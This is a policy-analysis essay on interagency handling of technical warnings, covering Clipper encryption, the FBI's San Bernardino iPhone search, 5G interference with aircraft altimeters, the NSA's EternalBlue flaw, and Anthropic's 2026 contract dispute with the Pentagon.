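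Some officials in the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, had doubts. John Gilmore (1993), in *Some FOIA results re Clipper*, published several of their memos after a freedom of information request. On 30 April Ray Pollari, an acting deputy assistant secretary, wrote that the computer industry's complaints about export controls were true and that it was "too late" to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Someone had found a copy of the DES program on the internet in three minutes and 14 seconds. The version that went to the deputy secretary of defense on 3 May left out both of Pollari's judgments and added that few people yet used DES. Another Defense official complained that an NSA draft consisted of "merely unsupported statements".

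These officials argued against the interests of an agency in their own department, which counts against the simplest form of "where you stand depends on where you sit". But both versions of the memo came after the public announcement, and Pollari noted that the president had already given his orders. Neither version shows whether anyone had raised the same doubts with Clinton while he was deciding.

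### Who controlled standards and exports

The agencies with formal authority over encryption were often not the ones that settled the outcome.

| Decision | Formal authority | Influence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption standards for federal agencies | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce | The NSA, whose lead NIST followed |
| Export licences until late 1996 | State, for products on its list of munitions | The NSA, which reviewed products and could stop them from leaving the list |
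| Export licences afterwards | Commerce, for commercial products | State, Defense, Energy, Justice and the arms control agency, which could review every application |

Congress passed a law in 1987 to limit the NSA's role in civilian standards, according to EPIC, a privacy campaign group. GAO found that the NSA kept much of its influence anyway. NIST had begun work on an encryption standard in 1982 but later dropped it at the NSA's request. Its next attempt, in 1991, could verify who sent a message but could not keep the message private, because the NSA and the FBI objected.

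GAO found that in a review that began in 1990, State offered Commerce jurisdiction over exports of mass-market encryption software, provided Commerce kept some foreign policy controls. State thought nobody could control the export of software that shops sold everywhere. Rivalry over turf doesn't explain this offer, because State would have given up some of its own authority. The NSA argued successfully against the transfer on national security grounds.

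NIST adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all the companies and individuals who commented had opposed it. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 298 comments from companies and individuals, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so they are a poor guide to public opinion. Seven federal organisations also complained that the government had not explained how the system would work, and their complaints are harder to attribute to a campaign. NIST replied that the attorney general was responsible for choosing who would keep the keys, and that this choice was outside the scope of a technical standard. As a result, companies and individuals had to comment on the chip without knowing who that would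 be.

### Blaze's discovery

The NSA gave Blaze the means to find Clipper's best-known flaw. After Blaze and a colleague published a fair summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters and supplied samples of a related device. Blaze asked whether publishing the results would be all right, and the NSA agreed. This personal contact improved the evidence, because an outsider without the hardware could not easily have run the tests.

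A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only after receiving the field containing the locked key and checking that the field was valid. Blaze found that a user could, by trial and error, produce a field that passed this check but was useless to an investigator, which would keep the call private even from the government.

Blaze sent a draft to the NSA in April 1994, and the *New York Times* obtained a copy in May. The official reply, NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, said that the method took about 28 minutes, too long for a telephone call, and that anyone hiding from the police could use another product. Both points were correct, but the second was also the critics' main objection to Clipper. NIST added that government researchers had known a user could defeat the feature and had accepted the risk. The public had not heard this when the government asked for comment.

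AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper, and few people bought it. In a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years.

### From State to Commerce

By 1996 the argument had moved to exports. That year, a 16-member National Research Council committee advising the government published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The 13 members with security clearances concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without the classified details. The committee also wrote that the executive branch lacked "a coherent voice" on the subject, and that companies sometimes waited months or years for an export decision.

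The State Department usually released software from its stricter export licensing system if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. *Export Controls* (1996), the National Research Council's chapter on licensing, says the committee could find no analysis behind that number, which was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student with one $83,000 computer broke a 40-bit message in eight days, and trying every key would have taken 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key on the same machine would take 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long, or about 2,700 years. The committee wanted 56-bit products to be easy to export.

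It argued against abolishing the controls. Foreign companies sold plenty of encryption, but few built it into popular general-purpose software, so restrictions on American products had slowed the spread of encryption. Keeping some controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adapt.

On 15 November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption from State's munitions list to Commerce's list. Commerce's usual rules were easier on exporters than State's. Under those rules, Commerce had to decide on a license within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product, and courts could review its decisions. State had no deadline, and courts could not review its licensing decisions.

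But Clinton removed some of these advantages when he made the transfer. His order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), freed Commerce from the duty to consider foreign competition. It also gave the Justice Department, the FBI's parent, the right to review licence applications and vote when departments disagreed. The accompanying memorandum, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), kept case-by-case review for most products at first. Commerce's rule, printed in the Federal Register (1996), linked the transfer to a plan for managing encryption keys worldwide. Clinton's order referred to "key recovery", which meant keeping a way to retrieve users' keys, as Clipper had.

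The move put Commerce in charge but kept the security agencies in the process and gave the FBI's side a seat. Commerce made the larger changes later. It eased the rules at the end of 1998, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses abroad, and to sell retail products to foreign governments. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption inside the United States, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). This was an early loosening of the deemed export rule, which Commerce would apply to AI models in 2026. The final version of *Revisions to Encryption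 Items*, in October 2000, removed the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

### What explains the reversal

The market and the technology best explain the direction of policy. Software encryption cost almost nothing to copy, customers had no reason to pay for a chip that the government could unlock, and faster computers were making 40-bit keys useless. Clipper would probably have failed whichever department sponsored it. But these facts don't explain the timing, because Pollari had described most of them in April 1993, almost seven years before the main relaxation.

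The delay is consistent with agencies protecting their own interests. The NSA blocked the State Department's early offer to give up control, and the security agencies kept a say after the transfer in 1996. But a unified government might also have delayed. Waiting was sensible if the intelligence gained from each extra year of weak encryption abroad was worth more than the lost sales, and the National Research Council accepted part of that argument. Nobody outside government can check whether it was, because the value of the intelligence is classified.

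Clinton's choices mattered at each step. He ordered Clipper, declined to make it compulsory and, in a White House letter to Congress, called the transfer to Commerce "my decision". But he approved Clipper in 1993 and gave up most export controls in 2000, so a fixed preference cannot explain both. He may have changed his mind as the facts changed, or yielded to pressure from industry and Congress. According to EFF, more than 20 House members wrote to his administration in May 1996 asking for looser controls.

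The episode gives little support to the idea that moving a decision to a friendlier department is enough to change the outcome. Policy barely changed when Commerce took over, and the large relaxation came later, without another change of department. Commerce's rules may still have made that relaxation easier to carry out.

### The FBI and the San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day FBI agents seized an iPhone that one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. It was locked with a passcode, and ten wrong guesses could erase its contents.

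Two FBI units might have been able to help get into the San Bernardino iPhone. The Cryptographic and Electronic Analysis Unit extracts evidence from devices, mainly for criminal cases. The Remote Operations Unit breaks into computers and uses classified techniques. They were in different sections of the same division. The following account comes from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018).

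The evidence unit led the search for a way into the phone. One of its senior engineers asked around informally and kept no record of whom they had spoken to. The unit's chief asked the engineer only whether they had checked with "everybody". The unit told the people it contacted that the phone's contents would probably be used in a criminal case, which may have led those people not to mention classified methods. The unit did not ask anyone to check with outside companies.

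On 9 February 2016 James Comey, the FBI's director, told a Senate committee that the Bureau could not get into the phone. Two days later, at a meeting of managers, the head of the section that included the evidence unit asked whether anyone had "any kind of solution". The remote unit's chief said that nobody had asked him before. He then began calling companies he worked with, without telling his colleagues. He already knew that one of them had finished almost 90 per cent of a method for opening this model of iPhone.

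On 16 February prosecutors told a federal court that they needed Apple's help and obtained an order requiring it. Apple contested the order. On 1 March Comey repeated that the FBI needed Apple. The outside company came forward with a possible method on 16 March and demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March. Prosecutors informed the court the next day, and a week later they reported that the FBI had opened the phone and no longer needed Apple. The phone held only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

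#### What the inspector general found

The inquiry began because Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, feared that she and Comey had given Congress false testimony. She suspected that people in the division had been able to open the phone but kept quiet. The inspector general found no evidence of this. The FBI had no way into the phone when Comey testified or when prosecutors first went to court, so what officials told Congress and the court was not inaccurate at the time.

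But those statements rested on the assumption that the units had talked to each other and tried everything, and the inspector general found that they had not. The evidence unit should have asked the remote unit's chief directly, and should have checked with trusted companies before telling anyone that only Apple could help. The FBI's leaders and the prosecutors should have known about the method that was 90 per cent finished when they decided whether to sue.

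Press and campaign accounts blurred this distinction. The inspector general's findings do not support the headline of EPIC's *FBI Concealed Crypto Capabilities* (2018), since the FBI had no capability to conceal. EPIC had also filed a brief in the case defending the phone's security features. Axios' *DOJ* (2018) reported that Comey had been "incorrect" but had not lied, whereas the inspector general had found the testimony accurate and the assumptions behind it wrong.

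The FBI's motive is harder to establish. The bureau had long wanted a legal victory on encrypted devices, and Hess called this phone the "poster child" for the problem. She wondered whether the evidence unit's chief had stayed silent to get a ruling against Apple. That chief admitted being frustrated when the case collapsed and asking the other chief why he had brought in an outside company. EFF, which campaigns against compulsory access to encrypted devices, took the findings as support for its long-held suspicion that the FBI cared more about a precedent than about the phone.

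The inspector general did not go that far. He concluded that the evidence unit's chief "may not have been interested in researching all possible solutions" and had concentrated on methods that prosecutors could disclose in court. The chief could have done this because he wanted a precedent or because he wanted usable evidence. The chief's annoyance in March shows what he wanted once a solution existed, but it is weaker evidence of why he had searched so narrowly in January.

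#### Habit, ambition or bad luck

The remote unit's chief blamed a "line in the sand" between national security work and criminal cases. A 2002 Justice Department policy required high-level approval before anyone used classified techniques in a criminal case, and he believed it had become part of the division's culture. The evidence unit's chief denied that such a line existed and described only a preference for unclassified methods. But neither could remember the remote unit ever having supplied a technique for one of the evidence unit's criminal cases before. The two units had failed to work together even when there was no lawsuit to protect, which makes routine a more likely explanation than a plan to get Apple into court.

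Senior managers did not know how strong this habit was. The head of the division told investigators that both units were available "each and every time" it needed to get into an encrypted device. Hess had sensed a problem. When a deputy told her that the evidence unit's section had no solution, she replied that this was not her question and told the deputy to ask everyone else.

The FBI as a whole had an interest in winning the case, but its leaders promptly told prosecutors about the new method, and prosecutors informed the court a day after the demonstration. This is evidence against a deliberate plan by the leaders, though prosecutors who knew of the method could hardly have kept arguing that only Apple could help.

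The FBI disputed that poor communication had caused any delay. It told the inspector general that, according to a representative of the outside company, the company had developed the method on its own as part of a larger project that many agencies wanted. The remote unit's chief had testified that the company had set the work aside and made it a priority only when he asked. The inspector general gave more weight to the chief's account, which matched what two other officials had said. The FBI had also not identified the company's representative or explained why the two had met.

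The two accounts lead to different conclusions about what better coordination could have achieved. On the chief's account, the company needed about five weeks. If he had called on the day agents seized the phone and the work had taken as long, the FBI would have had its method in early January, almost six weeks before going to court. That is optimistic, because the company may have been less far along in December. On the FBI's account, the method would have arrived in March even if he had called earlier, but the court and the prosecutors would have known that a solution might be close.

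President Obama's wishes explain little of this sequence. The inspector general described no White House role in the search or the lawsuit, but he was examining the FBI's statements and had no reason to look for one. Stronger evidence is that the important omissions happened several levels below the director and concerned questions that presidents don't normally hear about.

After the case ended, managers ordered the evidence unit to check with the remote unit whenever it needed to get into a device. Until then, the FBI had no written procedure for this, or for confirming its capabilities before swearing to a court that it could not unlock one. It later replaced the leaders of the units involved and began a reorganisation.

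### What official records add and leave out

An inspector general can ask people who disagree the same question and compare their answers with documents. In the iPhone case, this exposed a gap between what managers believed and what the units did, which a reporter with only one side's account could easily have missed. The FBI also had to put its objections in writing, so readers can weigh them.

The findings are still limited by their reliance on memory. The inquiry began five months after the FBI opened the phone, and the crucial conversations had left almost no written record. The remote unit chief's supervisor first said the two had not discussed the phone early on, then changed his account after reading a draft of the findings. He produced a handwritten note from December 2015, but the inspector general thought it did not settle the matter. The only account of the senior engineer's search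 comes from the engineer's chief.

Officials wrote the declassified memos before they knew how Clipper would turn out, so Pollari could not have adjusted his doubts to fit its failure. But the NSA blacked out most of the FBI's December 1992 memo, so the FBI's thinking is much better documented than that of the NSA, which built the chip. Gilmore also published only the documents he considered more interesting, and as an opponent of the NSA in court, he had reason to choose ones that showed officials' doubts.

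## Two technical warnings that crossed agency lines: 5G near airports and the NSA's software flaws

The two FBI units in the iPhone case had a common boss who could order them to talk. Often, though, a warning must pass from the agency that understands a danger to a separate agency that can act on it. In 2020 the US aviation regulator feared that new 5G phone signals would disturb aircraft instruments, but an intermediary agency did not forward its letter to the decision makers. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company, although the government had a procedure for deciding when to disclose such flaws.

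### The altimeter warning

Radio altimeters measure an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Pilots need them to land in fog, and terrain-warning systems depend on them too. The altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz (GHz). In early 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of the airwaves, decided to auction part of the C-band, from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz, for 5G.

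The FCC left a gap of 220 megahertz (0.22 GHz) between 5G and the altimeters. Boeing had asked for 100 megahertz, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's account of a later congressional hearing, *Communication Breakdown*. But some older altimeters pick up signals from far outside their own band, because their designers did not expect nearby frequencies to be heavily used. The minimum standard for altimeters dated from 1980, according to GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2024).

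In October 2020 RTCA, a non-profit that develops technical standards for aviation, published a six-month study of the problem. Experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part. The study concluded that, without precautions, 5G in this band could cause "catastrophic failures leading to multiple fatalities". RTCA (2020) announced that it was submitting the work to the FCC.

The FAA itself went through its parent, the U.S. Department of Transportation. On 1 December, a week before the auction, the department (2020) wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that represents the executive branch before the FCC. It asked the NTIA to seek a delay and to put the letter on the FCC's public record. The NTIA did not file the letter. The auction opened on 8 December and raised $81 billion, according to a staff memo in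 *Finding the Right Frequency* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2023), the record of a February 2022 hearing.

Adam Candeub, who ran the NTIA until a few days after the letter was sent, defended the agency in *Biden's FAA must learn to work with others*, an opinion piece in The Hill. He wrote that NTIA engineers had found the RTCA study unconvincing, that the FAA had not answered their questions, and that the letter contained no convincing evidence the FCC hadn't already reviewed. Checking other agencies' claims is part of the NTIA's job, but it could have forwarded the letter and stated its disagreement. Candeub also wrote that the FAA had apparently never raised the matter with the interagency committee on radio use, which the NTIA chairs, but the House staff memo cites a letter the FAA sent to that committee on 30 September 2019.

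Filing the December letter might have changed little. The FCC already had the RTCA study, and DeFazio (2020), the chairman of the House transportation committee, asked it for a postponement the day before the auction. The FAA could also have written to the FCC directly, as the Eno Center for Transportation points out. But the record lacked a formal objection from the government's safety regulator, which would have been harder to dismiss than one from industry.

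GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2021) found that the FCC and the NTIA had no clear process to follow when agencies could not reach consensus. The two had not updated their agreement on working together for almost 20 years.

### How much proof of danger is enough

US rules define interference as harmful if it "endangers the functioning" of a safety service, but the agencies disagreed about the burden of proof. At the hearing, Representative Garret Graves said the FCC looks for evidence of a problem, while the FAA looks for proof that there is none. If the evidence were incomplete, the FCC would let 5G go ahead and the FAA would stop it, even if their engineers agreed on every measurement.

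Steve Dickson, the FAA's head, testified that the commercial aviation system allows less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure. He put American traffic at 50,000 flights a day, or about 18 million a year. If the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each flight, it permits roughly one catastrophe in 55 years. A one-in-a-million risk, which would be trivial for a phone network, would mean about 18 catastrophes a year. FAA officials told GAO that a phone company may accept a 1 per cent chance of briefly losing coverage, but the same chance of a crash in fog is unacceptable.

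The two industries also tested different situations. T-Mobile argued that an FAA-backed study had not shown harmful interference under reasonable scenarios. Aviation officials replied that safety equipment must also work in the worst permitted conditions. Dennis Roberson, a telecommunications consultant who testified at the hearing, called the danger real but an "edge case", limited to unusual circumstances and few aircraft. His description fits both sides' evidence, and it reassures phone companies even though airlines still have to plan for such cases.

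The wireless industry pointed out that about 40 countries had introduced 5G without confirmed interference with aircraft. But according to the House staff memo, most of those countries used lower power, kept 5G further from the altimeters' frequencies, or restricted transmitters near airports.

### How the dispute ended

The FAA needed to know where each transmitter would be, how powerful it was and where its signal pointed. Dickson testified that the FAA had sought this information for over a year, then found that the FCC did not have it. Phone companies considered it a trade secret. DeFazio said the FAA made a specific request on 2 November 2021, a month before the planned launch.

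Without the data, the FAA could impose only a broad restriction. On 7 December 2021 it prohibited landings that depend on altimeters wherever it judged that 5G might interfere with them. Airlines for America, the airlines' trade group, estimated that the rule would have affected 345,000 passenger flights if it had applied in 2019.

AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch twice and began sharing the data in December. On 3 January 2022 they accepted buffer zones at 50 airports. On 18 January, the day before the launch, they agreed to wider zones, covering at least two miles around the runways at 87 airports. They left about 500 towers switched off, but more than 90 per cent of the planned network went ahead. The share of the commercial fleet cleared to land in poor visibility rose from 45 per cent to about 90 per cent by the end of the month. Alaska Airlines still cancelled more than 50 flights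 over three days at one foggy airport in Washington state.

New equipment solved most of the remaining problem, though nobody ever ruled on which agency had been right in 2020. About 5,300 aircraft and 11,500 altimeters needed upgrading, and the FAA told GAO that US airlines had upgraded most of them by the end of September 2023. All 21 companies with licences in the band also signed voluntary agreements to limit their transmissions.

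Rivalry over turf explains little of this dispute, since neither regulator wanted the other's job. The president's wishes explain the auction better. Candeub describes it as part of President Trump's effort to stay ahead of China in technology, and Congress had told the FCC to study the band for commercial use. But officials in Trump's Transportation Department asked for the delay, and President Biden's transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, pressed the same concern a year later. The department kept its position after the White House changed parties, as "where you stand depends on where you sit" would predict. The evidence also changed little, though, so the department's officials may simply have been applying its safety standard.

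A lack of personal contact may have mattered. DeFazio said at the hearing that the NTIA had five temporary heads during Trump's presidency. Candeub left within days of the letter. An official who expected to stay would have had more reason to follow up on the letter.

The government has since fixed part of the process for handling such disputes. The FCC and the NTIA signed a new agreement in August 2022, and a White House memorandum of November 2023 told the NTIA to notify the FCC of a dispute and escalate it if the agencies could not settle it. But GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026) found that the NTIA and the Defense Department still had no documented process for a recent study of whether different users could share a band. The FCC is now considering allowing 5G on frequencies even closer to those used by altimeters. In comments on that proposal, the Joint Aviation Community (2026), a group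 of aviation organisations, asked the FCC to coordinate its rules with the FAA's from the start.

### The procedure for software flaws

Spies and police can break into computers by using a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Criminals can use the same flaw if they find it, so telling the maker protects everyone who installs the fix. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. An earlier version, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), was secret until the government released it in redacted form.

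The current rules come from the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually known as the charter. It favours disclosure unless the government can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. The steps are:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw, unknown to the public, reports it to the secretariat and recommends disclosure or secrecy.
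2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their interests and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If a member objects, its experts have seven business days to look for agreement with the agency that reported the flaw.
5. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by a vote. It normally meets once a month.
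6. A member whose interests are at stake can contest the decision, which then goes to the National Security Council's more senior committees.
7. If the government chooses disclosure, it tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board reviews that choice every year.

A disputed flaw can therefore take 13 business days to reach the board, wait up to a month for a meeting, and take another seven business days to reach the maker. Without an appeal, that adds up to about eight weeks, though the board can meet sooner in an emergency.

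Ten bodies have seats: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. Agencies without a permanent seat, such as the health department, can join if they show that a flaw concerns them, but they would first have to learn that the flaw exists.

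Members consider defensive needs, the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and the effects on relations with companies and with other countries. On defence, they ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as limiting the government's use of the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

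The charter assigns no weights to these questions, so members who agree about everything else could reach opposite decisions by relying on different studies of how often outsiders find the same flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws within a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that outsiders find a particular flaw within five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or 25 per cent. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent. Even at 15 per cent, the five-year chance is 56 per cent.

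### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. They said it had produced valuable intelligence, but that some officials had questioned whether to keep such a dangerous flaw secret.

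In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools, and in January 2017 it advertised a set for Windows. The NSA reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. The exact date of that warning is not public, but Microsoft cancelled its usual February updates and released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

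On 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch came out, attackers released WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files, demanded payment to unlock them, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. A security researcher slowed the outbreak on the first day by registering a web address that made most copies of the program stop. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, another destructive program, NotPetya, spread through the same Windows flaw. The security company Flashpoint (2017) noted that both attacks were still fresh in people's minds when the White House published the charter.

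Earlier disclosure would probably have reduced the damage, but nobody can say by how much. Most infected computers ran versions of Windows that the March repair covered, but their owners had not installed it. If Microsoft had released a repair in 2012, owners would have had five years to install it instead of two months. The repair would also have covered Windows XP, which many hospitals still used, because Microsoft did not end general support for that version until 2014. But the NSA would have given up five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge.

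WannaCry alone does not prove that the NSA was wrong to keep the flaw secret. The decision is easier to criticise from August 2016 onward, because by then the NSA knew that somebody had stolen some of its tools, and an enemy was much more likely to have this one already. Whether the delay until early 2017 was reasonable depends on when the NSA could tell which tools were missing, which it has not disclosed.

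The White House published the 2017 charter six months after WannaCry, so the charter could not have governed these choices. An interagency process already existed, but the government has not disclosed whether the review board ever considered EternalBlue.

### Secrecy, the NSA's role and the exemptions

The Open Technology Institute, which campaigned for reform, welcomed the new information in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) but described the process as highly secretive. Outsiders still could not see individual decisions. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), White House cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce argued that the government needed to use some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise escape notice.

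Officials also said that the government disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it found. That percentage is a poor measure of danger, because an agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep one like EternalBlue. It also doesn't show how long agencies used a flaw before disclosing it.

Critics objected to the NSA serving as secretariat because the agency has an interest in keeping flaws secret. In 2016, two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, recommended that Homeland Security take over the role. A 2017 bill in Congress would have made that department the board's chair, but it did not pass. The government could answer that the secretariat only handles the paperwork, while a White House official directs the process and the members decide. That official was Joyce, who had previously run the NSA's hacking unit. He knew the subject unusually well, but his appointment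 did little to reassure people who feared the NSA's influence.

The agencies that use flaws (Defense, Justice, the CIA and the intelligence director's office) hold four of the ten seats, which is not a majority. Their advantage comes from information. The agency that finds a flaw describes it first, recommends what to do and knows how useful it is in operations. A Treasury official who doubts that description has five business days to find a reason to dispute it.

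Britain's equivalent board gives the defensive side more authority. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, announced in 2018 that a senior official, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre, would chair the board. The centre protects British networks but is part of GCHQ, so the board is still inside the agency that wants to use the flaws.

Exemptions can keep a flaw from reaching the American board. The charter allows agreements with companies or foreign governments to restrict disclosure, and part of its list of exceptions is classified. In April 2016 Amy Hess of the FBI said that the bureau could not submit for review the method it used to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone, because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Officials might have a good reason to sign such a contract, since a seller may refuse to deal otherwise, but an agency can also choose one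 to avoid review.

Congress later required yearly reports on the process. According to a summary that became public in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten it had first reviewed in earlier years. The summary did not give the number kept secret, so readers could not calculate the share disclosed.

### More flaws than the board can discuss

AI has sharply increased the number of reported software flaws. By mid-2026 the count was more than 46 per cent above forecast, with about 66,000 expected for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Changes in reporting account for part of the rise. AI-discovered flaws were as likely as others to be exploited in the first half of the year, according to a company's analysis in CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*.

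Most of these flaws never enter the government's process, because companies and researchers report them directly to the software's maker. But government agencies can use the same tools. If they found 2,000 flaws in a year and members disputed one in ten, the board would have about 17 disputes to settle at each monthly meeting. Members would have to meet more often or accept more of the finders' recommendations without examining them.

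AI also makes secrecy less valuable. If better tools raised the chance that outsiders would find a flaw in any given year to 30 per cent, the flaw would have only a 17 per cent chance of staying secret for five years. Agencies would then have a stronger reason to disclose early, even if they cared only about their own operations. In its 2026 proposals on AI-discovered flaws, the security company Rapid7 called for an update to the process.

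### Scoring the two cases

The table applies the six tests of a sound response. Because so much about EternalBlue is secret, some of its scores are uncertain.

| Test | C-band | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|
| The warning arrives in time | Partly. The FCC had the study before the auction, but not the FAA's letter | Partly. Microsoft repaired the flaw before the leak, after years of secrecy |
| Someone independent checks it | Partly. NTIA engineers read the study, but the FAA lacked transmitter data until December 2021 | Unknown. The tool clearly worked, but nobody has published a review of the risk |
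| Officials consider several options | No in 2020, yes by January 2022 | Unknown |
| The measure fits the risk and the law | Yes, once buffer zones had narrowed the flight restrictions | Doubtful after August 2016 |
| People carry it out as intended | Mostly. The companies kept towers off and airlines upgraded altimeters | Partly. Microsoft issued a repair, but many users did not install it |
| Officials review and can reverse it | Yes. The FAA's exemptions expired each month | Weak. Some officials raised doubts, but disclosure came only after the theft |

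The C-band response scores better mainly because of what happened in its last two months. Many people outside government knew about the danger, and they had to bargain because the launch date was close. Airlines could threaten cancellations, phone companies had paid billions for their licences, and Congress could question all of them in public. Hospitals running Windows had no comparable influence over EternalBlue because they did not know about it.

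A formal process for handling warnings would have helped the FAA most in 2020, when such a process could have required the FCC to answer the warning before selling the licences. Software flaws already had a formal process, but the NSA, which had the most to lose from disclosure, also knew the most about each flaw. An outside technical reviewer might correct that imbalance, though faster deadlines would not. A rule requiring agencies to reconsider a decision as soon as they suspect a theft, instead of waiting for the annual review, might also correct it.

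## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled over a contract clause. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for anything the law allows, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses. The altimeter warning and the Windows flaw both involved a technical danger, but in this case nobody had reported that Claude could do anything newly dangerous. The quarrel left the company and senior officials distrusting each other a few months before the government had to judge a warning about Anthropic's models.

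### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

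Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

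Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

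Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

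Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March, using two laws. It was the first such designation applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because all challenges under one of the laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

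### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. But the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| Question | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions does the law cover? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a system |
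| Does Anthropic fit? | No. The law is aimed at covert acts, not open bargaining | Yes. The company's motive is irrelevant |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version first | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Did officials punish the company for its speech? | Yes | No. They acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did it get a fair hearing? | No | Yes. A hearing afterwards was enough |
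| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

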